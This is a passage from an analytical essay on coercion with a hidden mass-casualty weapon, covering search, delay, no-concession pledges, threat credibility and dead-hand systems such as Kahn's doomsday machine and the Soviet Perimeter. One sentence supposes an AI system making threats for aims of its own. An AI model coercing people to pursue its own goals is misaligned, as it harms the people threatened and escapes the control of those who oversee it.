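Basayev got a great deal of publicity, but Russia agreed to withdraw from Chechnya only after Chechen fighters retook Grozny, the regional capital, in August 1996. He had gained more with ordinary weapons in June 1995, when his men seized well over a thousand hostages at a hospital in the southern Russian town of Budyonnovsk. After Russian troops failed to take the building by force, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin negotiated with him by telephone and agreed to halt the fighting, open talks and let the attackers go home. The Russian government knew what Basayev held in Budyonnovsk and could watch him release the hostages once he had his terms.

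## What the target can do instead of conceding

At Budyonnovsk the Russian government also knew where Basayev was. Its troops had surrounded the hospital, and he could not leave without its agreement. Dolnik (2003) contrasts sieges like this with kidnappings, in which nobody outside the group knows where the captors and hostages are. Kidnappers who are refused can kill their hostages and disappear, according to HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas*, but they could no longer escape if the police found the hiding place and the kidnapping became a siege.

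A coercer with a hidden weapon is in the kidnapper's position, but the target can try to weaken that position before deciding whether to concede. Each option affects a different part of the compliance condition. Searching for the weapon or attacking the group raises s, the chance of stopping the weapon in time. Preparing for an attack lowers H, the harm. Threatening to punish the group or its helpers may lower r, the chance that the group would use the weapon after a refusal. A public policy of never conceding raises C, the loss from conceding, because a government that gave in would also suffer for breaking its word.

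### Searching, preparing and playing for time

In 2009 the CIA intercepted a conversation between two Taliban leaders in Pakistan that suggested the group had acquired "nuclear devices". The report proved unfounded, but Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, quotes an official who remembered the whole policy-making community being very alarmed. President Obama, who was reluctant to use American ground troops against the Islamic State, later said he would send them in to take a nuclear weapon from it. Neither case involved a demand, but if one had come, the government would presumably have searched for the weapon while it negotiated.

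A search can help the target even if it finds nothing. Suppose searchers have a 2 percent chance each day of finding a real weapon, or about 50 percent over five weeks. A government that initially thought there was a 50 percent chance the weapon was real should lower that to about one in three after five weeks of finding nothing, because the search would always find nothing if the threat were a hoax, but only about half the time if the weapon were real.

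That can be enough to change the decision. In the first row of the earlier table, the target's belief in the weapon was 50 percent, and conceding was worth 60 and cost 50. If that belief falls to one in three, conceding is worth only 40, and the target should refuse. A weapon that has escaped the searchers may also be harder to stop, which favors conceding, but s would have to fall from 50 percent to below about 38 percent before conceding was worth more than it cost.

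The government risks little by searching until the deadline, provided the coercer keeps to it. This is one reason hostage negotiators try to gain time. Faure (2004), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, lists their usual rules, which include avoiding deadlines and appearing to make trade-offs while giving nothing away. A coercer who knows these rules will discount any promise to comply and wait for the concession itself.

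Stalling past the deadline is more dangerous because the weapon may be real and the coercer may use it, but the target learns something if nothing happens. If 40 percent of coercers with a real weapon would have struck by the deadline, a target that thought the weapon was 50 percent likely to be real should lower that estimate to 37.5 percent when no attack comes. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a bargaining model in which the length of a hostage incident similarly depends on each side's impatience and bargaining costs, and on whether threats turn out to be bluffs.

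Preparation works best against a limited weapon. In the same example, reducing the harm from 1,000 to 800 would cut the value of conceding to 48, just below its cost. If the harm were 1,000,000, halving it would not change the decision. Evacuation is also hard if the coercer has not revealed which city is in danger. The authorities at Lake Tahoe could empty the casino because they could see the bomb.

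Delay helps the target only for a while. Morgan (2011) points out in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* that governments struggle to keep up an intense defence when they cannot tell how serious or immediate the danger is. Searchers also follow their best leads first, so the chance of finding the weapon probably falls from one month to the next. But delay is also hard for the coercer, which has to keep the weapon working and guarded, and keep everyone who knows about it loyal.

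### Quick demands and slow ones

A government can release a prisoner in a day, but it needs months to withdraw an army. The 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban gave foreign troops fourteen months to leave Afghanistan. If searchers have a 2 percent chance each day of finding the weapon, the weapon has a 98 percent chance of staying hidden through a one-day exchange but only a 16 percent chance of staying hidden for three months. A group that demands a withdrawal therefore has to keep its weapon hidden, and its threat believable, until the troops have left.

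The target can also begin a slow concession without meaning to finish it. It can announce a withdrawal, move a few units, and stop or reverse the process if it finds the weapon. This is harder when the demand is to release a prisoner, because the target cannot easily take back someone who has already left the country. The coercer might demand a withdrawal in stages, but then it must repeat its threat at each stage, usually with the same single weapon.

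Budyonnovsk fits this pattern. Russia halted the fighting and let the attackers go home within days, but it withdrew from Chechnya more than a year later, after a battle for Grozny. This argument is based on how threats work, and only a few cases support it. Quick demands often fail too. The kidnappers who seized foreigners in Lebanon in the 1980s wanted the release of comrades imprisoned in Kuwait and did not get it.

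The Lebanese kidnappings also complicate the claim that time favours the target. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that the kidnappers seized nearly a hundred foreigners, and that holding them gave the group political importance and protection against American retaliation. The last surviving hostages did not come home until 1991. The threat stayed hidden for years, but it was to a small number of people, in a country where the United States had little control.

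It is hard to imagine a government leaving a mass-casualty weapon hidden in one of its own cities for years. Even if the group never meant to use it, the weapon might go off by accident, or a rival faction might seize it. If the combined chance of these events were 2 percent a year, it would be about 18 percent over ten years. With a harm of 1,000, the expected loss would be about 180, more than three times the loss from meeting the original demand. A government that conceded would therefore still have strong reason to keep searching for the weapon.

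Governments live with their rivals' nuclear arsenals, which carry similar dangers, because they cannot remove them without risking a nuclear war and they expect the threat of retaliation to keep their rivals cautious. A small group with one hidden weapon has no other means of resisting, so finding the weapon would end the threat. The Conrad character's arrangement with the police, in which he asks only that they leave him alone, is therefore less stable than it looks. A hidden coercer who asked to be left alone would be asking the target to stop looking for the weapon, and the target could not safely agree.

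### Keeping silent or keeping control

While the target searches, the group's leaders have to decide how to control a weapon they may not be near. Ackerman, who studies terrorism and unconventional weapons, finds almost no earlier work on the question. *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (Ackerman, 2019) starts from a dilemma that nuclear-armed states also face. Leaders want their weapons to always be available when they order an attack and never go off when they haven't, but measures that help with one tend to make the other harder.

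In Ackerman's terms, leaders can keep the decision for themselves (an assertive posture), hand it to the people holding the weapon (delegative), or give those people a fixed plan to follow whatever happens (predetermined). He cites a study of eight complex terrorist attacks with conventional weapons, of which four were assertive, three delegative and one predetermined. In the 2008 Mumbai attacks, for instance, the attackers stayed in contact with handlers in Pakistan by telephone. Eight cases are too few to show which posture is usual, but they show that some groups can direct an operation from far away.

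Each arrangement gives the target a different opportunity and also affects the bargaining. In the table below, the middle column comes from Ackerman, and the last column follows from the compliance condition.

| Who decides | How the target can disrupt it | Effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders | Attack them, or intercept or block their messages | They can call off an attack, but staying in contact may expose them |
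| The people with the weapon | Little, if they are competent and loyal | The leaders cannot be sure of keeping a promise of restraint |
| Nobody, because there is a fixed plan | Create obstacles that the plan did not foresee | Nobody can extend a deadline or accept a compromise |

The dilemma is worse for a coercer than for a group that only wants to attack. An attacker can send people off with a weapon and never contact them again, but a coercer has to negotiate, change its terms, and stop the attack if the target complies. Ackerman thinks that "nuclear hostage-taking" depends on reliable communication with the target, some proof of the weapon, a demand the target would rather meet than risk a detonation, and leaders who are willing to compromise. Leaders who stop communicating to avoid being found can do little of this. If they also lose contact with their own people, the target has more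 reason to expect an attack even after it gives in, so q rises.

Ackerman expects that a group with several well-hidden weapons and secure leaders would tend to keep central control, while a group with one weapon and exposed leaders would tend to delegate control or set a plan in advance. If so, a weak group, which might seem to gain most from a hidden weapon, would probably have the least control over it. This is untested reasoning that assumes all else is equal. Ackerman and a colleague built a model to predict how a group would arrange control of its weapons, but they designed it for groups that want to detonate one. He writes that applying it to coercion would mean adding factors, chiefly how easily the target could find and strike the leaders and weapons, how many weapons there are, and how widely the group has spread them.

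The same uncertainty makes it dangerous to attack the leaders. Ackerman imagines an American president who learns that a Taliban faction has three nuclear weapons and roughly where its leaders are. The defence secretary believes a strike could kill them and perhaps destroy the weapons. The national security adviser objects that the weapons may already be elsewhere, with people authorised to use them if the leaders die, and that the group may only want to bargain. If the leaders have kept control, killing them might stop an attack, but otherwise it might cause one. Hunting them also makes delegation more likely, since leaders who feel constantly in danger tend to hand decisions to others.

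### Punishing people who have no territory

A state that used a nuclear weapon could expect to lose cities, armies or its government in return. Morgan finds that many terrorist groups are very poor candidates for this kind of deterrence, because they have no accumulated assets at risk, some members do not fear death, and some would welcome a violent response that spread hatred of the target. The target may not know whom to strike. An AI system that made threats for aims of its own might be even harder to punish.

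Research on crime suggests that a high chance of capture deters people more than a severe punishment does. Morgan doubts that even near-certain capture would stop the most committed terrorists, so he would aim mainly at the people who finance, supply and transport them. Many have careers, money and families to lose, and they are easier to find than the terrorists. He also argues that threats work better when combined with reassurance. A supplier who expects to spend his life in prison whatever he does has little reason to turn informer, but one who expects leniency might lead searchers to the weapon. Morgan recognises that offering leniency to people who helped with such a plot would be politically difficult.

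States are the most important potential helpers, since a group would probably have to get a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, from a state's stocks. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, examine the fear that a government might give a terrorist group a bomb and escape blame. They reason that a leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly, so giving the bomb to a group makes sense only if the leader expects to remain anonymous.

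Researchers have estimated the chance of tracing an attack by looking at how often investigators have traced conventional terrorist attacks. Leah's *Article Review 25* (2013) puts the rate at 40 to 45 percent for attacks of all sizes and about 73 percent for attacks that killed at least 100 people. Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears* puts it at 36 out of 37, or 97 percent, for attacks that killed ten or more people on the soil of the United States or a major ally. Thirty-seven is a small number of cases, and some of the attributions may have rested on a group's own claim of responsibility. Press partly answers the second concern by pointing out that the United States had firmly traced the September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

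Investigators would still have to identify the group's sponsor. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, because a government would only trust a bomb to a group it knew well, and most such groups have one or two sponsors. In 2013 they counted only one sponsor of terrorism, Pakistan, with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The number has since grown. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017, and by 2025 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if the uranium were enriched further. Investigators would still start with only a few suspects.

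A thief or a rogue official is a more serious problem for the argument. Leah notes the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad. When a reader of their blog post suggested that a government might blame a rogue faction for a deliberate transfer, Press replied that no sane leader would stake his country on his enemies' mercy. That is a good answer for deliberate transfers, but it doesn't explain how to deter a theft the government did not know about. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) also warned against relying heavily on tracing nuclear material to support retaliation, because the prospects for deterrence were uncertain.

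Since 2006 the United States has threatened to hold states "fully accountable" for passing nuclear weapons or material to terrorists, a phrase that Litwak calls deliberately ambiguous. He thinks a threat to retaliate against Russia over a stolen weapon would not be credible, because Russia could devastate the United States in return. Harsh threats against careless governments may also make them less willing to cooperate on security. A government that has lost a weapon could help the target search for it, but it may deny that anything is missing if it expects punishment.

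Lieber and Press's figures describe what happened after attacks, but a coercer wants concessions before one. The demand can give investigators an early clue by showing what the group wants, but they would not have the physical evidence that an explosion leaves. The figures are therefore stronger evidence about whether a state would arm a coercer than about whether the target could find the weapon by the deadline.

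### Pledges never to concede

The United States adopted its policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers after a 1973 attack in Khartoum, Sudan. Members of Black September, a Palestinian group, seized several diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. They killed the American ambassador, his deputy and a Belgian diplomat. Supporters of the policy argue that if hostage-takers never gain anything, they will stop taking hostages.

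Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit itself in this way. In their model, which Sandler and Arce summarise, the government first decides how much to spend on security, and the terrorists then decide whether to attack. One way to write the terrorists' choice is that an attack is worthwhile when

(1 − f) × [g × M + (1 − g) × N] > f × L

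Here f is the chance that the operation fails, g is the chance that the government gives in, and L is what the terrorists lose if the operation fails. M is what they gain if the government gives in, and N is what they gain if it refuses, for example through publicity. If everyone believes the government's pledge not to give in, g is zero. But if f is 0.2, N is 5 and L is 10, the terrorists' expected gain is still 0.8 × 5 = 4 and their expected loss is only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so they attack. With these values of f and L, the pledge prevents the attack only if N is less than 2.5.

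Often g is not zero either. Before an attack, the government does not know how much harm a refusal will cause, and it may find that the hostages are too valuable to lose. Economists call a pledge not to concede time-inconsistent, because a government that makes it sincerely may later have good reason to abandon it. In May 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom Palestinian gunmen had seized at Maalot. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Lapan and Sandler conclude that a pledge would reliably stop hostage-taking only if terrorists believed it completely, the government knew in advance how much harm refusing would cause, the terrorists could gain only through concessions, and the government spent enough on security to make the operations fail.

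A pledge not to concede is much harder to keep against a hidden mass-casualty weapon than in a kidnapping. In the example where conceding is worth 60 and costs 50, the pledge holds if breaking it would do more than 10 in damage to the government's reputation. With a harm of 1,000,000 and the same probabilities, conceding is worth 60,000, and it is hard to see how a loss of reputation could outweigh that. The pledge would then matter little unless the government also doubted that conceding would make it safer.

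Lapan and Sandler's 1993 model does not support an absolute refusal to concede either. The government does not know how strong the terrorists are and judges them by their first attacks. It does better by conceding to groups whose early attacks pass a certain threshold than by never conceding, although it will sometimes give in to a weak group that has used up most of its strength. A coercer with a single mass-casualty weapon gives the government no early attacks to judge by.

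The evidence on whether pledges prevent kidnappings is mixed. In the 1970s Jenkins and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later kidnappings. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) examined three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more between 1978 and 2013.

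*American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, a research summary from the Washington think tank New America, reports that citizens of countries that make concessions do not seem to be kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Ransoms could still pay for more kidnappings overall without making kidnappers more selective about nationality, particularly if they seize whichever foreigners they can reach. The comparison therefore does not show that concessions are harmless, but it does show how much worse hostages have fared when their governments refused to make them.

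Jenkins concludes that the fate of the kidnappers matters most, and that kidnappings decline where the authorities catch kidnappers and destroy their groups. This gives a government facing a hidden weapon a reason to pursue searches and arrests as well as pledging not to concede. A public pledge can also lead a government to concede in secret, as happened with the arms sales to Iran. A coercer who wanted publicity would gain little from a secret deal, but one who wanted money or a prisoner released might prefer it, and the government could give way without admitting that it had broken its word.

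## Why anyone would carry out the threat after a refusal

Suppose a government keeps its pledge and refuses to concede. If the group uses its hidden weapon when the deadline arrives, it kills a great many people, but the prisoner it wanted released stays in prison. The group then has nothing left to threaten with, and governments everywhere will try to kill or capture its members. If it does nothing, it keeps the weapon and can wait, ask for less or try another government. A group that cares mainly about its demand therefore has good reason not to carry out the threat, and a government that works this out in advance has good reason to refuse.

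This makes it hard to raise r, the coercer's resolve as the target judges it. In his 1959 lecture, Ellsberg gave four ways to make a threat believable even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Threateners can bind themselves so they have no choice, stake something they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or seem irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational).

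Doing nothing can also hurt the group. Suppose the target thinks that 40 percent of groups with such a weapon would certainly strike at the deadline and the rest never would. If the deadline passes without a strike, the target concludes that this group never will, so r falls from 40 percent to zero. Searchers may also find the weapon while the group waits. And a group that expects the government to destroy it whether or not it strikes has no reason to fear retaliation. These considerations weaken the case against striking, but the group would still need something to gain by it.

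### The largest risk worth running

The target does not have to be sure that the group would strike. The bank teller in Ellsberg's example should have paid if he thought there was more than a one in five chance of acid in his face. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, uses the same idea to study surprise nuclear attack. There, the critical risk is the chance of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. For a threat, it is the largest chance of punishment at which refusing still pays:

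critical risk = (value of refusing unpunished − value of complying) ÷ (value of refusing unpunished − value of being punished)

Suppose a group demands a prisoner's release. The government values refusing without an attack at 0, releasing the prisoner at −50, and refusing and then suffering an attack at −1,000. The critical risk, meaning the chance of a successful attack above which conceding is better, is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 percent. If the government thinks the weapon is 50 percent likely to be real, and that it has a 50 percent chance of stopping an attack, the chance of a successful attack is a quarter of r, the probability that a group with a real weapon would try to use it after a refusal. Conceding is therefore better only if r is above 20 percent.

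This assumes that releasing the prisoner ends the danger. If a 4 percent chance of attack remains afterward, the value of complying falls to −90, the critical risk rises to 9 percent, and r has to be above 36 percent.

If the harm were 1,000,000 and complying were safe, an r of one in 5,000 would be enough to justify it. No government could be that sure the group would hold back, and this is the best reason to think a mass-casualty threat could work even though carrying it out makes little sense. But the compliance condition also implies that, with a harm that large, the government's decision depends almost entirely on whether conceding makes an attack less likely.

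Ellsberg's main example in 1960 shows how a more frightening weapon can make an attack more likely. He considers a proposal to put American missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to discourage one. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, so Soviet leaders might attack on a weaker suspicion that an American strike was coming.

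A hidden weapon could similarly push the government towards force. Suppose raiding the group would do the government 100 units of harm and halve the chance of an attack. If an attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the raid is worthwhile when the chance of an attack without it is above 20 percent. If an attack would do 1,000,000 units, the raid is worthwhile when that chance is above one in 5,000. A larger weapon therefore gives the government more reason to raid the group as well as more reason to concede.

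### Punishing one target to impress the others

Extortionists often carry out their threats because other people are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an online essay, imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, he can burn down that person's shop to scare the other nineteen into paying, so he might even want someone to resist. If burning the shop costs him 30 and the others then pay 5 each, he collects 95.

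Even this reason to punish can fail if everyone knows which target is last. The extortionist gains nothing by punishing the last target, because there is nobody left to deter, so that target can refuse safely. Punishing the nineteenth of twenty targets then cannot change what the twentieth does, so the nineteenth can refuse too, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. Punishment can still deter later targets if they are unsure whether the extortionist always punishes, because each punishment makes them more afraid that he does.

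A group with one weapon cannot use it to punish one government and then threaten another with it. It might hope to bluff about having a second, since a government cannot count hidden weapons and would be much more likely to believe in a second after the first had gone off. But the group would be making this demand of a government whose people it had just killed in large numbers. Giving in would look like rewarding the massacre, so C, the cost of conceding, would probably be far higher than before. Investigators would also have physical evidence to follow.

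A hidden coercer also has difficulty staking something on its threat. A well-known organisation could announce its ultimatum publicly and risk losing its followers' respect if it backed down, but an anonymous group has no reputation to lose. A public ultimatum would also make conceding more humiliating for the government.

Reputation matters more to the government than to the group, because giving in could encourage other extortionists. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener who expects a refusal would not make the threat. Refusing now can therefore help the government in later disputes, while a group with one weapon may have no later disputes in which to make up for what it loses by using it.

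### A danger that neither side fully controls

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem is "the threat that leaves something to chance". The coercer creates some risk of disaster and keeps it up until the other side yields, rather than promising to cause the disaster. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* illustrates this with two quarrelling climbers who share a rope. If one threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other can ignore him, because both would die, but may take the danger seriously if he moves to the edge, where he might slip.

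Suppose the climber would gain 10 by getting his way and lose 1,000 by falling. He would never choose to fall, but he might accept a 0.5 percent risk of falling, an average loss of 5, for a good chance of gaining 10. The danger has to threaten both climbers, or one of them could ignore it. It also has to be partly outside their control, or the threat would again depend on someone choosing to jump.

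States with nuclear weapons can create such a danger by fighting, or by coming close to it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that a deliberate nuclear strike on a state able to strike back would be "tantamount to suicide" unless the attacker's survival was already in danger. He therefore attributes the peace between nuclear states to the fear that a conventional war would escalate by accident. In his model, such a war can end at any moment in a conventional victory or a nuclear exchange:

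chance of a nuclear exchange = n ÷ (n + a ÷ [w × (1 − w)])

Here n is the rate at which accidents or mistakes turn the war nuclear, w is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, and a sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n is 0.02 a week and a is 0.05, the chance of a nuclear exchange is about 9 percent when the sides are evenly matched (w = 0.5) and about 3.5 percent when the defender is 90 percent likely to win (w = 0.9). Evenly matched wars last longer, which leaves more time for an accident or mistake.

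A group without an army has no battlefield where things could go wrong. It could say that its weapon might go off by accident or that one of its members might disobey orders. But these dangers would last as long as the group kept the weapon, even after the government conceded. They would raise the chance of an attack after refusal (p) and after compliance (q) by similar amounts, and so give the government little reason to concede. The leaders might also be far from the weapon, in which case only retaliation would endanger them.

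A concession might reduce the risk if the search itself caused it. People guarding a weapon might panic as the police approached, and calling off the police would remove that danger. This would support a demand to be left alone, but stopping the search would leave the weapon in place.

Armed states can often threaten something smaller than a mass-casualty attack. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a "power-risk tradeoff", in which the actions that put pressure on an opponent also make escalation more likely. It argues that conventional threats against a nuclear-armed state need, among other things, a limited option that could succeed without escalating further than the challenger wants. A group whose only weapon is a mass-casualty weapon lacks such an option.

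### A contest over who will run more risk

The American political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into mathematical models. His *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* uses a bargaining game between two states that could destroy each other to give resolve and critical risk firmer foundations. In this kind of brinkmanship game, the states take turns either backing down or raising the risk of a disaster that neither wants. Each state has to judge how much risk the other will bear, whereas Ellsberg's blackmail victim has to judge whether the threatener will punish a refusal.

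The formula for critical risk gives each side's limit if prevailing replaces refusing unpunished, backing down replaces complying, and disaster replaces punishment. Suppose backing down is worth 0 to both states. One would gain 20 by prevailing and lose 80 in a disaster, so it should accept a risk of up to 20 percent. The other would gain 10 by prevailing and lose 190 in a disaster, so it should accept a risk of only up to 5 percent. If both knew these limits, the second state would back down at once.

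Real states do not know each other's limits, and the more determined side does not always win. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) found that a state can even become less likely to prevail as its resolve increases, because its choices also depend on what it believes about its opponent. A resolute state may give up early because it expects a stubborn opponent, while a less resolute state keeps going because it expects a weak one.

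Powell later added military strength to the contest. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a challenger faces a trade-off between using more force and running more risk. It uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side.

This kind of contest requires a way to raise the danger a little at a time, but a group with a single hidden weapon can only use it or not use it. The government can take many smaller steps, including searches, arrests and raids. The contest still looks attractive for a small group with little to lose, because its critical risk is higher than that of a government with cities to protect.

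*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) considers the fear that a small nuclear state could threaten American cities to keep the United States from meeting its commitments. Powell concludes that a national missile defence would make such a state more likely to back down, but could also increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. One possible reason is that a government will push harder when it feels better protected. A government confident of finding a hidden weapon might make the same mistake.

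### Wanting to strike, or seeming to

The threat would be easy to believe if the group wanted to use the weapon anyway, but such a group would have little reason to stop after the target complies. The table below keeps the example in which the weapon is 50 percent likely to be real and the target has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. The harm is 1,000 if the weapon is used and 50 if the target concedes. Only the target's view of the coercer changes, and the percentages are invented.

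| How the target sees the coercer | Would strike after a refusal | Would strike after compliance | Value of conceding | Does conceding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the demand | 2% | 0% | 5 | No |
| Enjoys destruction | 90% | 85% | 12.5 | No |
| Takes revenge for refusals, otherwise keeps promises | 90% | 10% | 200 | Yes |
| Somewhat mad | 55% | 25% | 75 | Yes |
| Very mad | 80% | 65% | 37.5 | No |

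The vengeful coercer has the most leverage, because refusal makes an attack much more likely. People do sometimes take revenge at great cost to themselves, so such a coercer is possible. But an unknown group would find it hard to show that it is vengeful without also seeming cruel. An anonymous group benefits somewhat from the target's ignorance, since a target that cannot rule out a vengeful group has to allow for one. The target also has to allow for a group that would strike whatever the target did.

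Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise to pretend to be mad. Ellsberg's 1959 lecture series included *The Political Uses of Madness*, and Casselman's column for the American Mathematical Society reports that Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures in the Harvard seminar of Henry Kissinger, who later became Nixon's national security adviser. The "madman theory" is now associated mainly with Nixon, who hoped his opponents would think he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. His nuclear alert of October 1969 failed.

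McManus (2021), in *Crazy like a Fox*, tested whether leaders with a reputation for madness do better in international disputes. She found that the reputation harms general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. During a crisis it sometimes hurts too, but may help under certain conditions. Her analysis suggests that the harm comes from a commitment problem, because a leader who seems mad has trouble convincing others that he will keep the peace. McManus says in an abstract for a talk at the business school CEIBS that the problem is worst when the reputation is very strong.

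McManus later published a correction for a coding error in her measure of the two sides' relative capabilities. The correction changed all the main regression results, though she says most of the changes do not affect the conclusions. The study is better evidence about national leaders than about hidden groups. Other governments can watch a leader for years, and many leaders who try to seem mad fail to convince anyone.

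An unknown group would have to make the same impression in a few messages, and trying to do so could make it harder to believe that the group has a weapon. A government that receives a wild, rambling ultimatum may conclude that its author could never have obtained a working weapon. A calm, precise ultimatum is better evidence of competence, but it also suggests that its author is too sensible to strike after a refusal.

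## Dead-hand systems: retaliation without a fresh human decision

A group that seems too sensible to strike after a refusal could try to give up the choice by linking its weapon to a device that fires under certain conditions and that nobody can stop. Such a system is called a dead hand, though the term also covers systems that need very little human input. A target that believes in the device no longer has to wonder whether anyone would choose to carry out the threat, so r, the coercer's resolve, is close to 1.

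In the running example, a group that cares only about its demand would strike 2 percent of the time after a refusal, so the target would lose 50 by conceding and avoid an expected loss of only 5. If the same group had a device that always fired after a refusal and never after compliance, conceding would avoid an expected loss of 250.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines spending $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life. It might be buried thousands of feet underground and connected to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the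 device. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing his own people, and he could not hope that an American president would decide not to retaliate.

Kahn then considers using the idea against lesser provocations. For his "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", the United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect violations, any of which would trigger the end of the world.

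Kahn thought neither machine was acceptable. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and the first paragraph of each side's code would probably forbid the other from having one. Some people would find building the machine more provocative than an attack. He objected most to the lack of control, since any deterrent can fail and a failure of this one would kill everybody before anyone could step in. Replacing the computer with human operators did not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few people such power over the whole world.

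Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents, according to a compendium of his work, Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). The doomsday machine is inexorable because nobody controls it, so it cannot also be controllable. Kahn expected the United States and the Soviet Union to reject it partly because both had much to lose. But he warned that other nations might become "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". A small group with a hidden weapon might be equally desperate.

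### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the ordinary launch procedure, which helps explain Perimeter's purpose. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If warning systems reported an attack, the leaders could send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. They would then wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to retaliate.

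If the leaders waited, a strike could kill them before they gave the order. Perimeter, one of several backups, used special missiles that could transmit the launch order directly to silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command. The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it could confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

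Accounts differ about how automatic the Soviet system was. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. His article, an early public account by an American specialist in nuclear command, also described a test on 13 November 1984 in which the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. According to Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), a Wired article based partly on interviews with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, a high official had to switch the system on during a crisis. The system would then check for signs of nuclear explosions and whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, authority to launch would pass to an officer in a protected bunker.

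Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode for Perimeter in the 1980s, but that the idea lacked the leaders' support and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. His account is the most persuasive because it draws on Soviet documents, though he says that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. If he is right, Perimeter is a dead hand only in the broad sense.

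Little of this is official. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the Russian defence ministry's website for the system's introduction in 1986. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin, a former Soviet air force officer, says most other information comes from rumours, including one that the system now relies on artificial intelligence.

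The secrecy seems self-defeating, because a machine that the enemy does not know about deters nobody, as in *Dr. Strangelove*. Soviet officials understood this. Podvig reports that they planned to tell the adversary when they switched on the automatic mode, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. They never did so, and he doubts that the Americans would have believed much of what Moscow told them about its procedures. The Soviet Union's 1982 pledge of no first use of nuclear weapons met considerable scepticism.

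Perimeter could help Soviet leaders even if nobody else knew about it. It made them more confident that their forces could retaliate after their deaths, so they had less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. Keeping it secret also made it harder for the Americans to look for ways to disable it. These reasons for secrecy are inferences, since the Soviet government never publicly explained its silence. They would not justify secrecy for a group using a dead hand to coerce, because its device is useful only if the target knows about it.

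### Why an attack is a better trigger than a demand

Perimeter's conditions were physical events. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, and operators can tell when a command post stops answering. The two are unlikely to occur together unless there has been an attack. Deterrence is also simple to comply with, because the adversary only has to refrain from attacking and knows whether it has done so.

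A compellent demand is often much harder to turn into conditions for a machine. In 2001–02 India demanded that Pakistan stop supporting cross-border terrorism. If India had automated the threat behind that demand, its engineers would have had to define "support", and decide what evidence would show that it had stopped and whether a later militant attack counted against Pakistan. Officials can argue about such questions for years. A government that believed it had complied might still be struck because the machine's data or definitions were wrong.

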